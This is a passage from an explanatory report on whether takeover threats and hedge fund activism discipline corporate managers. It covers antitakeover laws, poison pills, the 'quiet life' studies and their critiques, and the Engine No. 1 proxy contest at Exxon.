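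Warner's leaders at first continued to support Netflix. According to Hindustan Times' *Paramount completes $81 billion takeover of Warner Bros Discovery in Hollywood mega-merger*, Paramount then raised its offer to $31, Netflix withdrew, and Warner signed a merger agreement with Paramount in February 2026. The deal closed on 6 October 2026.

| How researchers define hostility | Classification | Reason |
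|---|---|---|
| Morck and colleagues: the board did not negotiate or accept the first bid, or managers contested it | Hostile | Warner's leaders preferred Netflix and resisted Paramount's offer |
| Cain and colleagues: unsolicited, with resistance for a time | Probably hostile | Warner resisted for about two months, but had already said it was open to a sale |
| The terms on which the deal closed | Friendly | Warner had signed a merger agreement |

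The definition of a hostile takeover can change the measured rate. Morck and colleagues classified bids by the target's first reaction because they wanted to know what had started the contest. They included companies that were sold to a friendlier buyer, known as a white knight, or whose managers bought them to keep a bidder out. By their count, 40 of 454 large companies were hostile targets in five years, or about 1.8% a year. The hazard rate in Cain and colleagues' series was only 0.23% at its 1987 peak. Company size explains some of the gap, since Cain and colleagues found that larger companies were more likely to be hostile targets, but the broader definition probably explains some of it too.

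Even if Paramount's bid counts as hostile, it may not be an example of the discipline Manne described. The 139% premium could mean that investors thought Warner's managers were wasting its assets, but it could also reflect the savings Paramount expected from combining the two businesses. CBS News' *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance* puts the savings target at $6 billion. A buyer could pay a high price for such savings even if it thought Warner was well run.

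Warner's resistance does not show that its managers were entrenched either. Directors may initially reject an offer to keep their jobs or to get a better price, and Warner's shareholders did receive an extra dollar a share. The board's eventual agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the buyer it preferred was gone by the time it accepted Paramount's offer.

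## Antitakeover laws and poison pills as natural experiments

Hostile takeovers became rare after the 1980s, but so much else changed in those years that a before-and-after comparison cannot show how managers behave when the threat recedes. Economists therefore used state laws as a natural experiment, an outside change that affects some companies and not others. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) reports that between 1985 and 1991 thirty American states passed business combination laws, which make it harder to take over a company against its board's wishes.

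Karpoff and Wittry count 38 states that passed an earlier type of antitakeover law between 1968 and 1982. The US Supreme Court struck down the Illinois version in 1982, partly because it reached far beyond the state's own companies. Legislators then wrote laws that covered only companies incorporated in their state. This happened to help researchers, because a company can be incorporated in Delaware and have all its factories in Ohio, so two neighbouring factories may belong to companies with different protection.

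### Three kinds of law

The laws all apply to a buyer who acquires a large stake in a company. The counts below come from Karpoff and Wittry, and *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much* (Baker 2025) explains how each law works.

| Law | What happens to the buyer | States |
|---|---|---|
| Business combination | The buyer must wait, typically three to five years, before merging with the target or making large asset deals with it | 33 |
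| Control share acquisition | The buyer's shares carry no votes unless the other shareholders restore them | 29 |
| Fair price | The buyer must pay the remaining shareholders a minimum price in a later merger, unless the board or a very large majority of shareholders approves | 27 |

Fair price laws deal with two-tier offers. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10, and a buyer offers $12 for the first 51% of them and $8 for the rest. A shareholder who thinks the company is worth $15 a share may still sell at $12, for fear of getting only $8.

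Business combination laws attracted the most research because many economists considered them the strictest. Buyers in the 1980s often borrowed heavily and planned to repay the debt by selling parts of the target. Bertrand and Mullainathan argued that the laws delayed such sales, which made takeovers harder to finance and so let management veto them. The board can waive the delay only if it approves the buyer before the buyer acquires a large stake.

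### How a poison pill works

While the states were passing these laws, companies were adopting a stronger defence, the poison pill. Delaware's Supreme Court approved an early form of it in 1985, in *Moran v. Household International*. If a hostile buyer merged with the company, this version let the other shareholders buy $200 worth of the buyer's stock for $100. It did not stop a buyer from holding a majority without merging, as James Goldsmith did when he took over Crown Zellerbach the same year.

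Lawyers soon added a "flip-in" provision, which lets the other shareholders buy shares in the target itself at a discount once the buyer's stake passes a threshold, typically between 10% and 20%. The *Moran* ruling did not cover this version, but two other Delaware rulings, in 1985 and 1986, supported similar unequal treatment of a hostile buyer. *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (Catan and Kahan, 2014) therefore treats pills as valid in Delaware from 1985.

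Suppose a buyer holds 20 million of a company's 100 million shares, which trade at $10, and this triggers a flip-in pill. The other shareholders may then buy two new shares at $5 each for every share they own. If they all buy the full amount, they get 160 million new shares and pay the company $800 million.

| | Before the pill | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $1,000 million | $1,800 million |
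| Number of shares | 100 million | 260 million |
| Value of one share | $10 | $6.92 |
| Buyer's stake | 20% | 7.7% |
| Value of the buyer's shares | $200 million | $138 million |
| Value of the other shares, minus the $800 million paid | $800 million | $862 million |

The buyer loses about $62 million, and the other shareholders gain the same amount. Those shareholders also have a reason not to sell to the buyer beforehand, since only those who still hold their shares can use the discount. Catan and Kahan wrote in 2014 that nobody had ever acquired a company with a flip-in pill in place. One investor deliberately triggered a pill, but did so to gain leverage in a business dispute.

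A board can usually adopt a pill within a day and without a shareholder vote, so companies without a pill are protected almost as well as those with one. Lawyers say such companies have a "shadow pill".

### The "quiet life" findings

Bertrand and Mullainathan used difference-in-differences to estimate the effects of business combination laws on companies. For example, suppose a Delaware company and a California company each own a factory in New York. After Delaware passes its law, hourly pay rises from $10.00 to $10.60 at the first factory and from $9.00 to $9.50 at the second. The 50-cent rise at the second factory is an estimate of how much pay would have risen at the first without the law, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining 10 cents. This estimate is only right if pay at both factories would have risen by the same amount without the law.

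Bertrand and Mullainathan's data came from government surveys of American manufacturing from 1976 to 1995 and included 224,188 annual observations of individual plants. About three-quarters of the companies had plants in more than one state, so the researchers could adjust for local conditions, such as a slump in Pennsylvania, that might otherwise look like an effect of Pennsylvania's law. They could not make this adjustment for white-collar pay, because those data came from a separate survey of head offices and similar sites.

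| Outcome | Estimated change after a business combination law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up 1.3% |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4% |
| Annual chance that a company shuts or sells a plant | Down 2.5 percentage points, from about 9% |
| Annual chance that a plant is newly built or bought | Down 1.9 percentage points, from 6–7% |
| Productivity | Down 1.3 percentiles in the industry ranking |
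| Return on capital | Down 0.8 percentage points, from about 21% |

Neither the total size of companies nor their spending on existing plants changed measurably, although many economists had expected managers with less to fear from shareholders to build empires. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager would prefer a "quiet life". Closing a plant means layoffs and confrontations with unions, opening one takes effort, and higher wages help to avoid disputes with workers. The only sign of empire-building was at head offices and other support sites, where staff numbers rose by 8% to 11%.

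If the findings are right, they are evidence that owners redirected managers without removing them. Fear of a takeover would have led managers to close old plants and hold down wages even at companies that no bidder ever approached, and this effect would not have appeared in counts of takeovers or dismissals.

The timing gives some support to this interpretation. Wages, plant closures and productivity did not change noticeably in the year before a law, and the effects on them grew afterwards. But plant openings at the companies about to gain protection were 1.7 percentage points higher than expected in the year before the law. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that this was not an early decline, but it still suggests that the two groups of companies were not following the same trend, which the method requires them to do. The estimated fall in return on capital is also fragile. It shrinks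 to 0.2 points when the analysis allows economic shocks to affect large and small plants differently.

### The pill as a rival explanation

The law professors Catan and Kahan argue that these laws cannot have had such effects because they hardly changed a company's ability to resist a takeover. A business combination law restricts what a buyer may do after acquiring a large stake. A flip-in pill stops the buyer from acquiring that stake, so the law has nothing left to restrict. A bidder who wins a board election gets past both, because the new directors can cancel the pill and approve the bidder under the law.

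Catan and Kahan consider business combination laws a weak defense even when the target has no pill. The laws mostly block deals between the target and its new owner, who can still have the target sell assets to somebody else and use the proceeds. They found seven hostile bids in which the board could not use a pill but had the protection of one of the standard antitakeover laws, and the law did not stop any of them.

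They also explain why companies might lobby for a law that adds so little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a court will make the board give up its pill, and that the law would then raise the chance of defeating the bid by 15 percentage points. The law raises the company's overall chance of defeating the bid by 1.5 points. That may be worth the modest cost of lobbying, but it seems too little to change how managers run their factories, especially as it matters only if someone makes a bid.

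Share prices offer a partial test of Catan and Kahan's argument. A 1989 study that Bertrand and Mullainathan cite found that shares fell by an average of about 0.5% when states passed business combination laws before 1987, so investors apparently thought the laws would harm them. But two studies of Delaware's 1988 law, which came after the state's courts had approved the pill, found no reliable fall, as the argument predicts.

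The argument is weaker outside Delaware. Between 1986 and 1989, courts applying the law of six other states, including New York and New Jersey, rejected flip-in pills or strongly suggested that they were invalid. By 1990, 24 states had passed statutes to validate them. Catan and Kahan reply that the validity of the older type of pill was less in doubt, and that the business combination laws were themselves legally uncertain until at least 1987, so the laws could have made much difference for only a few years.

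Bertrand and Mullainathan's estimates of the "quiet life" effects hardly changed when they left out companies incorporated in Delaware, which made up 45% of the total. For example, the reduction in plant closures was still 2.5 percentage points. Delaware companies must therefore have changed about as much as the others. If pills had made the laws redundant, the effects should have been concentrated outside Delaware. Either Delaware's 1988 law gave managers something that the pill did not, or the estimates reflect something other than protection from takeovers.

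### Errors in the data and the choice of comparison

Catan and Kahan also checked which companies the laws covered and when. They classified a sample of 2,391 companies as Bertrand and Mullainathan would have done, and found that this gave the wrong starting year of protection for 10.5% of them. Some errors came from misdated laws, and others from assuming that a law covered every company incorporated in the state. New York's law, for instance, at first applied only to companies based there, which excluded 52 of the 184 companies in the sample that were incorporated in New York.

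The error rate rises to 66% if a valid pill also counts as protection, but that figure depends on accepting Catan and Kahan's legal argument, whereas the 10.5% rate is based on factual mistakes alone. Catan and Kahan considered this study one of the more careful ones.

Companies can also change the state in which they are incorporated. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked 200 companies and found that only three had moved, whereas Catan and Kahan found that about 12% had moved between 1985 and the mid-1990s. A company that moves may be choosing its takeover law, in which case the law is not an outside change. Most of the moves, however, were out of California, which had unusually takeover-friendly rules. Moving cost only about $40,000 to $80,000, even for a company with 100,000 shareholders. Catan and Kahan argue that more companies would have moved if the laws had made a real difference.

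They also doubt that companies in states without a business combination law are a fair comparison. In their sample, these companies had median assets of $21 million, compared with $65 million for the rest, and their directors and executives typically owned 28% of the shares instead of 15%. The recession of 1990–91, which came as many of the laws were taking effect, may have affected the two groups differently. Bertrand and Mullainathan had partly anticipated this objection by repeating their analysis using only companies in states that passed a law at some point. Most of the results held, although the rise in production workers' wages was no longer statistically significant.

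Catan and Kahan re-examined three other studies in detail. One had found that managers owned less of their company's stock after an antitakeover law passed, but managers in the states with these laws had owned less all along, and the effect disappeared once Catan and Kahan allowed for this. The results of the other two studies, on company debt and bond yields, also disappeared after corrections. The published version of their article, *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes*, concludes that "decades of empirical studies have yielded little empirical knowledge". Catan and Kahan also gave reasons to distrust Bertrand and Mullainathan's analysis of plants and wages, but they did not re-run it, so they did not show that its results would disappear.

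### Companies that lobbied for their own protection

Many of the laws began with lobbying by one company that feared a takeover. The insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's law, and executives of the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's. Bertrand and Mullainathan thought this helped their case, because a law that one company obtained is an outside event for all the others in the state. For the company that lobbied, however, the law is more like a defence it chose. Karpoff and Wittry add that most states let companies opt out, so even boards that had not lobbied had some choice about coverage.

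In a 2018 article, *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, Karpoff and Wittry measured how much such details matter. Baker describes and replicates their main analysis, which covers more than 80,000 company-years between 1976 and 1995. In a simple model, business combination laws were associated with changes in all seven outcomes tested, including profitability, investment and debt. After Karpoff and Wittry accounted for other antitakeover laws, major court rulings and companies that had lobbied, only three associations remained statistically significant: slower asset growth, higher overheads and more debt. The estimated fall in return on assets shrank from 1.7 percentage points to 0.8, and a fall of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

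The estimated effect of an antitakeover law on return on assets was 20 percentage points more favourable for companies that lobbied for it than for other companies. The law is unlikely to have caused so large a difference, so something else was probably happening at the lobbying companies when they sought protection.

Karpoff and Wittry still reject the claim that the laws were redundant. They argue that using a pill can hurt directors, so boards will not use one against every unwanted bid, and a state law may protect managers when they don't. They also found that business combination laws were more strongly associated with higher overheads, and possibly with lower profitability, after a federal appeals court upheld Wisconsin's law in 1989. That would make sense if managers relaxed only once they were confident that the laws would survive.

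The evidence on debt is less reassuring. An earlier study by Garvey and Hanka found that companies reduced their debt after gaining protection from takeovers, by 1.3 percentage points a year relative to others. Karpoff and Wittry's models show an increase of about 2 points. The two studies used different companies and definitions, but their opposite results make it hard to put much trust in the effect.

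### Newer estimators

Baker looked for a more general flaw that could explain why so many studies had found effects. He first tested the explanations others had offered. The differences between Karpoff and Wittry's simple and fuller models were small enough to be due to chance, so legal context may matter less than they thought. Correcting the data on where companies were incorporated did not change most of the estimates much, which counts against Catan and Kahan's emphasis on data errors. However, the correction was only partial because it relied on electronic filings that began in 1994.

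When states pass antitakeover laws in different years, standard difference-in-differences compares some companies that have just gained protection with companies that already had it. The resulting estimate can be wrong if a law's effects build up over time.

Suppose a law raises wages by an extra 1% for each year it is in force. State A passes it in 1985 and State B at the start of 1990. Over 1990 and 1991, the law adds about 2% to wages in both states. Comparing B with A would make B's law appear to have no effect, because the comparison subtracts the continuing effect of A's law. In other cases, the same problem can exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. Newer estimators avoid it by comparing newly protected companies only with those that don't yet have protection.

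Baker applied such methods to Karpoff and Wittry's seven outcomes and found little evidence that antitakeover laws consistently affected them. Even with the older method, year-by-year results showed that many of the differences arose at times when a law could not have caused them.

Similar reversals occur in other areas of research. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) used AI agents to re-estimate 355 results from 40 business papers. Between 18% and 25% of the comparisons changed sign, depending on which newer method was used. Because these papers cover many subjects, the figures are a reason to check older studies of takeover laws but are not evidence against any particular one.

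Repeated use of the same laws also increases the risk of false positives. Karpoff and Wittry identified 81 papers that relied on this kind of antitakeover law. If each had tested a single outcome that the laws did not affect, about four would have found a statistically significant effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Most papers test several outcomes, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

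Baker's analysis is the strongest challenge so far to the general claim that these laws changed how companies behaved. But it is still a draft, and its seven outcomes come from company accounts. They do not include wages, plant openings or plant closures, so the best-known "quiet life" findings have not yet been tested in the same way.

### The effect of the laws on hostile bids

Researchers could settle part of the argument by checking whether the laws reduced hostile takeovers, but hostile takeovers are so rare that the estimates are uncertain. A 1988 study found that takeover attempts rose by 48% less in states that passed laws, but its data ended in 1986, before most business combination laws were passed. In 1995, Comment and Schwert found little evidence that the laws made takeovers less frequent.

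Cain and colleagues documented the decline in hostile takeovers since the 1960s and studied 17 takeover laws. Their conclusions changed between the 2014 draft, which Catan and Kahan summarise, and the article published in 2017.

| Law | 2014 draft | 2017 article |
|---|---|---|
| Fair price | No significant effect | Fewer hostile takeovers |
| Business combination | Fewer hostile takeovers, but not in every version of the test | No discernible effect |
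| Poison pill | More hostile takeovers | No discernible effect |

The draft's result for pills was odd, since a defence should not encourage hostile bids. Catan and Kahan pointed out that the draft did not adjust for general booms and slumps in takeovers. Pills became valid during the boom of the mid-1980s, and takeovers of all kinds fell around 1990, soon after Delaware passed its business combination law. The draft could therefore have attributed the effects of the boom to pills and those of the slump to the law.

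The published article is the better guide, and it casts doubt on the "quiet life" findings. If business combination laws did not reduce hostile takeovers, they are less likely to have made managers feel much safer. Managers may have overestimated the protection the laws gave them, but that explanation becomes less convincing as the years pass and hostile bids continue to succeed.

The fair price result is plausible because those laws directly restricted the two-tier offers that hostile bidders were using. But it is not conclusive, because many large companies already had similar rules in their own charters. A survey of 424 *Fortune* 500 companies found that 158 had such a rule by 1987, so a state law would have added little for them.

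Cain and colleagues also combined the laws into an index of takeover protection. Companies with more protection had lower market values, as we would expect if protection entrenched their managers. But when someone bid for these companies, their shareholders received a higher premium. A board that can refuse an offer can also bargain over the price, so shareholders are not necessarily worse off when there are fewer hostile takeovers.

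### Why the pill is hard to study

A law that barely changed the threat of a takeover is a poor test of how managers respond to that threat. Baker's results therefore weaken the evidence that managers relax when the threat recedes, but they do not show that managers ignore it. Mikkelson and Partch's finding that boards replaced fewer managers after takeovers declined is still relevant.

The pill was a much larger change, but it reached too many companies at once to make a good experiment. The 1985 ruling applied to Delaware companies, about half of all listed companies, and other states soon followed. Catan and Kahan estimate that more than 90% of the companies in their sample gained some form of takeover protection within five years. Researchers therefore have few unprotected companies for comparison, and cannot easily separate the pill's effects after 1985 from those of the economy.

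A few remaining experiments affected far fewer companies, so only large effects would be easy to detect. Some state legislatures approved poison pills that their own courts had rejected, and Massachusetts required its companies to elect directors in stages, which makes a board slower to replace.

Even a perfect estimate would measure only one of the owners' powers, because shareholders can still replace the board of a company that has a pill. Bidders responded to pills by combining their offers with proxy contests, so control of a company came to depend more on winning board elections and less on buying shares.

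## Hedge fund campaigns and the Exxon board contest of 2021

A poison pill stops a hostile buyer from accumulating shares, but a shareholder with 6% of a company can still ask the others to elect new directors. Activist hedge funds specialise in this kind of pressure, buying stakes in companies they think could be worth more and then pressing the boards for changes. A hedge fund is a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people, whose managers typically keep about a fifth of any profit. Unlike most mutual funds, it may put a large part of its money into one company.

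Hedge fund campaigns are far more common than hostile takeovers. Brav, Jiang and Kim put the number of targets at 200 to 300 listed American companies a year. That is 5% to 7.5% of the roughly 4,000 companies at risk, compared with at most 0.10% a year for hostile takeovers since 1995.

### From a stake to a shareholder vote

An activist fund usually starts by buying shares quietly. Once it owns more than 5% of a company and wants to influence management, it must disclose its stake and intentions to the SEC in a Schedule 13D filing. The deadline was shortened from ten days to five business days in 2024. The fund then negotiates with the company over its demands. If that fails, it may ask for board seats, and as a last resort it nominates its own candidates and fights a proxy contest.

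Gantchev (2013), in *The costs of shareholder activism*, modelled a campaign as a series of decisions about whether to continue to the next stage. Funds rarely publish what they spend, so he estimated the average cost of each stage from this model.

| Stage | Estimated average cost |
|---|---|
| Negotiating over demands | $2.94 million |
| Seeking seats on the board | $1.83 million |
| Proxy contest | $5.94 million |
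| Whole campaign | $10.71 million |

The total is about twenty times the amount spent in Bebchuk's example of a challenger who would lose money on a worthwhile contest. Gantchev found that costs reduced activists' returns by more than two-thirds, to an average close to zero. The most successful quarter of activists still earned more on their activist investments than on their other investments, which may explain why funds keep running campaigns.

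Other estimates are much lower. *Leader-Follower Dynamics in Shareholder Activism* (Cetemen, 2026) cites $2.43 million, from a later study by Albuquerque, Fos and Schroth. *Counting the cost of a proxy fight* (Booth, 2025) reports that activists budgeted about $1.8 million on average for contests in the 2025 season, and companies about $4.6 million. Activists who won at least one seat spent nearly $5 million, about three times as much as those who won none. A fund that expects to win has more reason to keep spending, so this difference doesn't prove that spending wins votes.

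### What activists achieved in 2001–2006

Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2008), in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance*, studied 1,059 campaigns by 236 funds at 882 American companies. They found most of these through Schedule 13D filings and added 27 campaigns by funds with smaller stakes from news searches. The median fund began with 6.3% of the company and held at most 9.1%, so it needed the support of management or other shareholders.

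In 511 of the campaigns, the fund said only that the company was undervalued or that it wanted to discuss ways to raise the company's value. Brav and colleagues could not judge whether these campaigns had succeeded. In the other 548, the fund stated a specific goal, and it achieved its main goal in 40.6% of them and won a partial concession in 25.8%. The claim that activists succeed two-thirds of the time comes from these figures, but the recorded successes make up only about 34% of all 1,059 campaigns. In a larger sample described in *Activism and Takeovers*, a lower share of the campaigns with specific goals, 52.4% of 611, at least partly succeeded.

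The table below gives results for some of the goals. A campaign with several goals appears in several rows.

| Goal | Campaigns | Success | Partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the company or its main assets | 148 | 37.0% | 26.7% |
| Pay out spare cash or borrow more | 134 | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| A more independent or representative board | 159 | 34.4% | 35.7% |
| Remove takeover defences | 60 | 21.7% | 43.3% |
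| Remove the CEO or chairman | 59 | 39.7% | 29.3% |

As the last row shows, the fund got the removal it wanted in about 23 of the 59 campaigns. In about 17 others, the CEO stayed but agreed to adopt policies like those the fund had proposed. A study of CEO turnover would count the removals as evidence of owners' power but the agreements as evidence against it.

Few of the 1,059 campaigns openly sought to remove the CEO, but CEO turnover rose across the targets. A year after a campaign began, it was 12.4 percentage points higher than at companies of similar size and valuation in the same industry. The gap had been 2.5 points in the year before the campaign, so it grew by 9.9 points, a large increase when normal turnover was 12.6% a year. These figures exclude CEOs who lost their jobs because the company was sold.

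Investors generally welcomed the campaigns. From 20 days before the announcement to 20 days after it, the targets' shares rose 7% to 8% more than market movements would explain, and the gains did not reverse over the following year. The gains were largest when the fund wanted the company sold. Campaigns about governance, including attempts to oust the CEO, had no statistically significant effect on the share price.

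Most of the gains were at small companies. In the month of the announcement, the average target's shares beat expectations by 5.1%. When Brav and colleagues weighted each company by its market value, the figure dropped to 1.6% and could have been due to chance. The funds' own profits were correspondingly small. The median stake cost $15.8 million at its largest, and a 7% gain on that is $1.1 million, less than Gantchev's estimate of the cost of the negotiations alone.

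### Whether the companies would have changed anyway

Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang (2015), in *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, followed targets for five years and found no evidence that short-term gains came at the expense of later performance, even in the campaigns that companies had resisted most. This is evidence against the criticism that activists raise the share price by cutting investment that a company will later need.

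A lack of long-term harm does not prove that activists caused the improvement. A skilled activist may buy shares in a company whose board is already losing patience with the CEO. If the board then replaces the CEO and the shares recover, the activist appears to have caused a change that it only predicted.

Brav and colleagues argued that activists do more than pick cheap shares. In 312 cases, investors already knew about the fund's stake because it had disclosed a significant holding at least 60 days earlier, yet the shares still beat expectations by about 4% when the fund announced a campaign. Shares also rose by 3.9 percentage points more when the fund began with hostile tactics, which it would hardly need if the managers were already planning the changes. When a fund gave up and sold, the shares fell by about 4%.

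The fall after a failed campaign may also occur because investors conclude that a well-informed shareholder has found something wrong with the company. Brav and colleagues admit that they cannot entirely rule out stock picking. Albuquerque, Fos and Schroth tried to measure its contribution by modelling how investors choose between activism and holding shares passively. They attributed 74.8% of the average announcement return to value that investors expected the activist to create, 13.4% to stock picking, and the remaining 11.8% to the way activists select their cases. On a 7% return, the activist's contribution would be about 5.2 percentage points.

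These percentages depend on the model and describe what investors expected, not what happened. The hostile campaigns are stronger evidence of owner control. Managers opposed the fund in these campaigns, yet the fund achieved at least part of its goal in 68.1% of them, slightly more often than in friendly campaigns. Some managers may have conceded only what they already intended to do, but it is unlikely that most of them publicly fought changes they wanted.

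### How Engine No. 1 won three seats at Exxon

In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund, began a campaign at ExxonMobil with about $40 million of stock, or 0.02% of the company. Exxon was heading for a loss of more than $22 billion that year, after a decade of heavy spending with disappointing returns. The fund wanted outside directors with experience in the energy industry, stricter standards for approving new oil and gas projects, and a credible plan for a world that used less fossil fuel. It also wanted executive pay to reflect the value created for shareholders. It nominated four candidates for the twelve-member board.

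Exxon opposed all four of Engine No. 1's candidates and added several directors of its own choosing before the vote. At the annual meeting on 26 May 2021, shareholders nevertheless elected three of the four, although the third result was not confirmed until June. Darren Woods remained CEO and kept his board seat.

Almost all the votes came from investors other than Engine No. 1. The three largest index fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, together held about a fifth of Exxon's shares, roughly a thousand times as many as Engine No. 1. BlackRock supported three of the hedge fund's candidates and Vanguard supported two. Large public pension funds had also backed the campaign.

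Cheffins doubted that index funds would do much to restore owners' control. The Exxon contest fits his account in that none of the three index funds started it. But they were willing to vote against the board once Engine No. 1 had found credible candidates and paid for the campaign, and they supplied the voting power behind it.

The contest was a poor financial prospect for a fund with a $40 million stake in Exxon. If it had cost the $10.71 million that Gantchev estimated for an average campaign, Exxon's shares would have had to rise by 27% for Engine No. 1 to break even. Booth lists Exxon among the contests whose budgets reached tens of millions of dollars. The shares rose by about 40% between the start of the campaign and the vote, but oil prices were recovering at the same time. The fund also gained publicity, and it launched its own index fund within weeks of winning. Few shareholders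 with a stake of that size could count on a similar rise in the share price or on benefiting from publicity.

A stake of 0.02% is also far below the 5% that triggers a Schedule 13D, so a dataset built only from those filings would miss one of the best-known victories in shareholder activism. The problem is common at very large companies. Cetemen notes that none of the five activists at Salesforce in 2022 reached 5%, a stake that would have cost about $6.5 billion.

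### Exxon's strategy after the vote

Winning seats is a means of redirecting a company, so the contest has to be judged partly by what Exxon did next.

| Date | Exxon's decision |
|---|---|
| November 2020, a week before the campaign became public | Cut planned investment to $20–25 billion a year through 2025, from $30–35 billion |
| Late 2021 | Kept that range through 2027 and planned $15 billion of lower-emission investment over six years |
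| January 2022 | Set an ambition of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050 |
| October 2023 | Agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion |
| December 2024 | Planned to invest $28–33 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, with up to $30 billion for lower-emission projects over 2025–2030 |
| December 2025 | Reduced the lower-emission plan to about $20 billion |

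Exxon's decisions in late 2021 and early 2022 look like a response to the vote. The company raised its budget for lower-emission investments severalfold and adopted a climate target it had previously resisted. However, the target covered only emissions from its own operations, not the much larger emissions from customers burning its fuel.

The restraint on spending is harder to credit to Engine No. 1, because Exxon made its largest cut before the campaign was public. By 2024, planned spending was also most of the way back to its old level. Exxon expected to produce 5.4 million barrels of oil and gas a day by 2030, up from 3.7 million in 2021, and it agreed to its biggest acquisition in decades while Engine No. 1's nominees sat on the board.

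This is not necessarily a defeat for the fund, which had asked for better returns on oil and gas projects and never asked Exxon to stop producing oil. Prices rose sharply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so a board that cared only about shareholders might well have invested more. Climate-minded investors who supported the campaign had more reason to be disappointed.

Chevron is a rough comparison, because it faced the same oil market and had no contested election. In the autumn of 2021 it too adopted a net-zero aspiration for 2050, covering its oil and gas production, and tripled its planned spending on lower-carbon businesses to $10 billion through 2028. In October 2023, the same month as the Pioneer deal, it agreed to buy the oil producer Hess for $53 billion. The two companies acted so similarly that the new directors can explain only a modest part of what Exxon did. The comparison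 may understate their effect if Chevron acted partly because of what happened to Exxon.

The contest is therefore strong evidence that shareholders could remove directors against management's wishes, even at one of the country's largest companies. The evidence that shareholders changed Exxon's course is weaker, and most of it covers the first year after the vote.

An activist can also influence a company without winning any board seats. Nelson Peltz's fund, Trian, lost its contest at Disney in 2024, when shareholders re-elected the whole board. But according to Andrew Freedman, a lawyer who specialises in activism, cited in Fortune (2024), the campaign could still be seen as a win. Disney's shares had risen by about 50% from their low in 2023. Measuring from the low makes the campaign look more successful, and the recovery may have had other causes, but counting only seats would miss any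 influence Trian had.

### Companies that change before an activist arrives

If boards fear activists, some will make changes in advance and never become targets. In *Governance under the Gun*, Gantchev, Gredil and Jotikasthira (2019) looked for this effect in industries where activists had been running campaigns. They used directors' connections to earlier targets to estimate how seriously each board was likely to take the threat. Companies with more of these connections were more likely to make the kinds of improvements targets made. Their market values rose, and activists became less likely to target them.

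A connected director might have learned useful ideas at the other company rather than become afraid. The researchers tested whether industry conditions or competition from the improved targets could explain the results, and concluded that they could not. But fear and learning would both lead an untargeted company to copy a target. The lower chance of becoming a target doesn't show which was the cause either, because a company that improved for any reason would be less attractive to an activist.

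Directors have reason to fear a proxy contest. Fos and Tsoutsoura (2014), in *Shareholder Democracy in Play*, studied all American proxy contests from 1996 to 2010 and found that incumbent directors afterwards held fewer seats, both at the targeted company and on other boards. Bad directors might lose seats even without a contest, so they compared directors at companies that elect only a third of the board each year. The election schedule was set long before the dissident appeared, so two directors of the same troubled company could differ only in whether they faced election during the contest.

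Directors who were up for election lost more seats. Fos and Tsoutsoura estimate that the median director loses $1.3 million to $2.9 million in income up to retirement. This is good evidence that a contest is costly to directors personally, which would give them a reason to act before one begins. It does not show how many do so, or whether they choose changes that benefit shareholders.

Celentano has also modelled how activists might discipline managers they never target. In this model, an activist makes the board more willing to replace the CEO and makes a takeover easier, so a CEO who expects a campaign has more reason to work hard.

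The counts also miss influence through private conversations. Levit (2018) describes talks between the software company BMC and the activist fund Elliott. BMC responded with a press release and a poison pill, so Elliott nominated directors and pushed for a sale. A buyer acquired the company a year later. Levit points out that the talks might have gone unnoticed if they had gone well.

### Contests since the universal proxy card

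At the time of the Exxon vote, each side in a contest sent out its own proxy card, and shareholders voting by proxy had to choose one. Since September 2022 American companies have had to use a universal proxy card, which lists both sides' candidates. Shareholders can now reject one weak director and keep the rest of the board. PwC's *The director's guide to shareholder activism* argues that this has made it easier for activists to win some seats.

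There has been no obvious wave of activist victories in board elections. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Recent Evolution of Shareholder Activism in the United States* counts 30 contests at Russell 3000 companies in 2024, or about 1% of the index. The dissident sought a majority of the board in 40% of them, close to the 44% in 2018. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Shareholder Activism Developments in the 2025 Proxy Season* (2025) reports that incumbent boards had an "abnormally high success rate" in 2024, and that few American contests had reached a vote in 2025 by the time it was written.

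The universal proxy card may still have strengthened activists, because a board that expects to lose a seat may offer them one. *When Should Boards Fight* (2025), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that about half of the contests announced in the 2025 season and not withdrawn ended in a settlement, up from 22% in 2001–2004. Some activists also avoid the cost of nominating candidates and only urge shareholders to vote against directors. Both trends reduce the number of contested elections without necessarily reducing shareholders' influence.

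### CEO exits within a year of a campaign

The bank Barclays counts CEOs who resign within a year of an activist campaign. Its totals were 24 in 2023, 27 in 2024 and a record 32 in 2025. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026) reports these figures and interprets them as a sign that activists are becoming less patient and boards more responsive.

But some of these CEOs, possibly many, would have left anyway. Russell Reynolds counts 141 campaigns in the S&P 500 in 2025, although this is probably the total for the whole United States, since otherwise there would have been more than one campaign for every four companies in the index. It also counts 56 in Japan, roughly half of all campaigns outside the United States. Together these figures imply roughly 250 campaigns worldwide. If each was at a different company and CEOs left at the 12.6% annual rate that Brav and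 colleagues reported for American companies in 2001–2006, about 32 would have left within a year without any pressure from activists.

The conclusion changes if Barclays' 32 CEOs all worked at American companies. Normal turnover at 141 companies would account for about 18 departures, leaving 14 that activists might have caused. The earlier estimate of a 9.9-point rise in turnover would also mean 14 extra departures. The total of 32 is therefore consistent both with no effect and with an effect as large as the one in 2001–2006.

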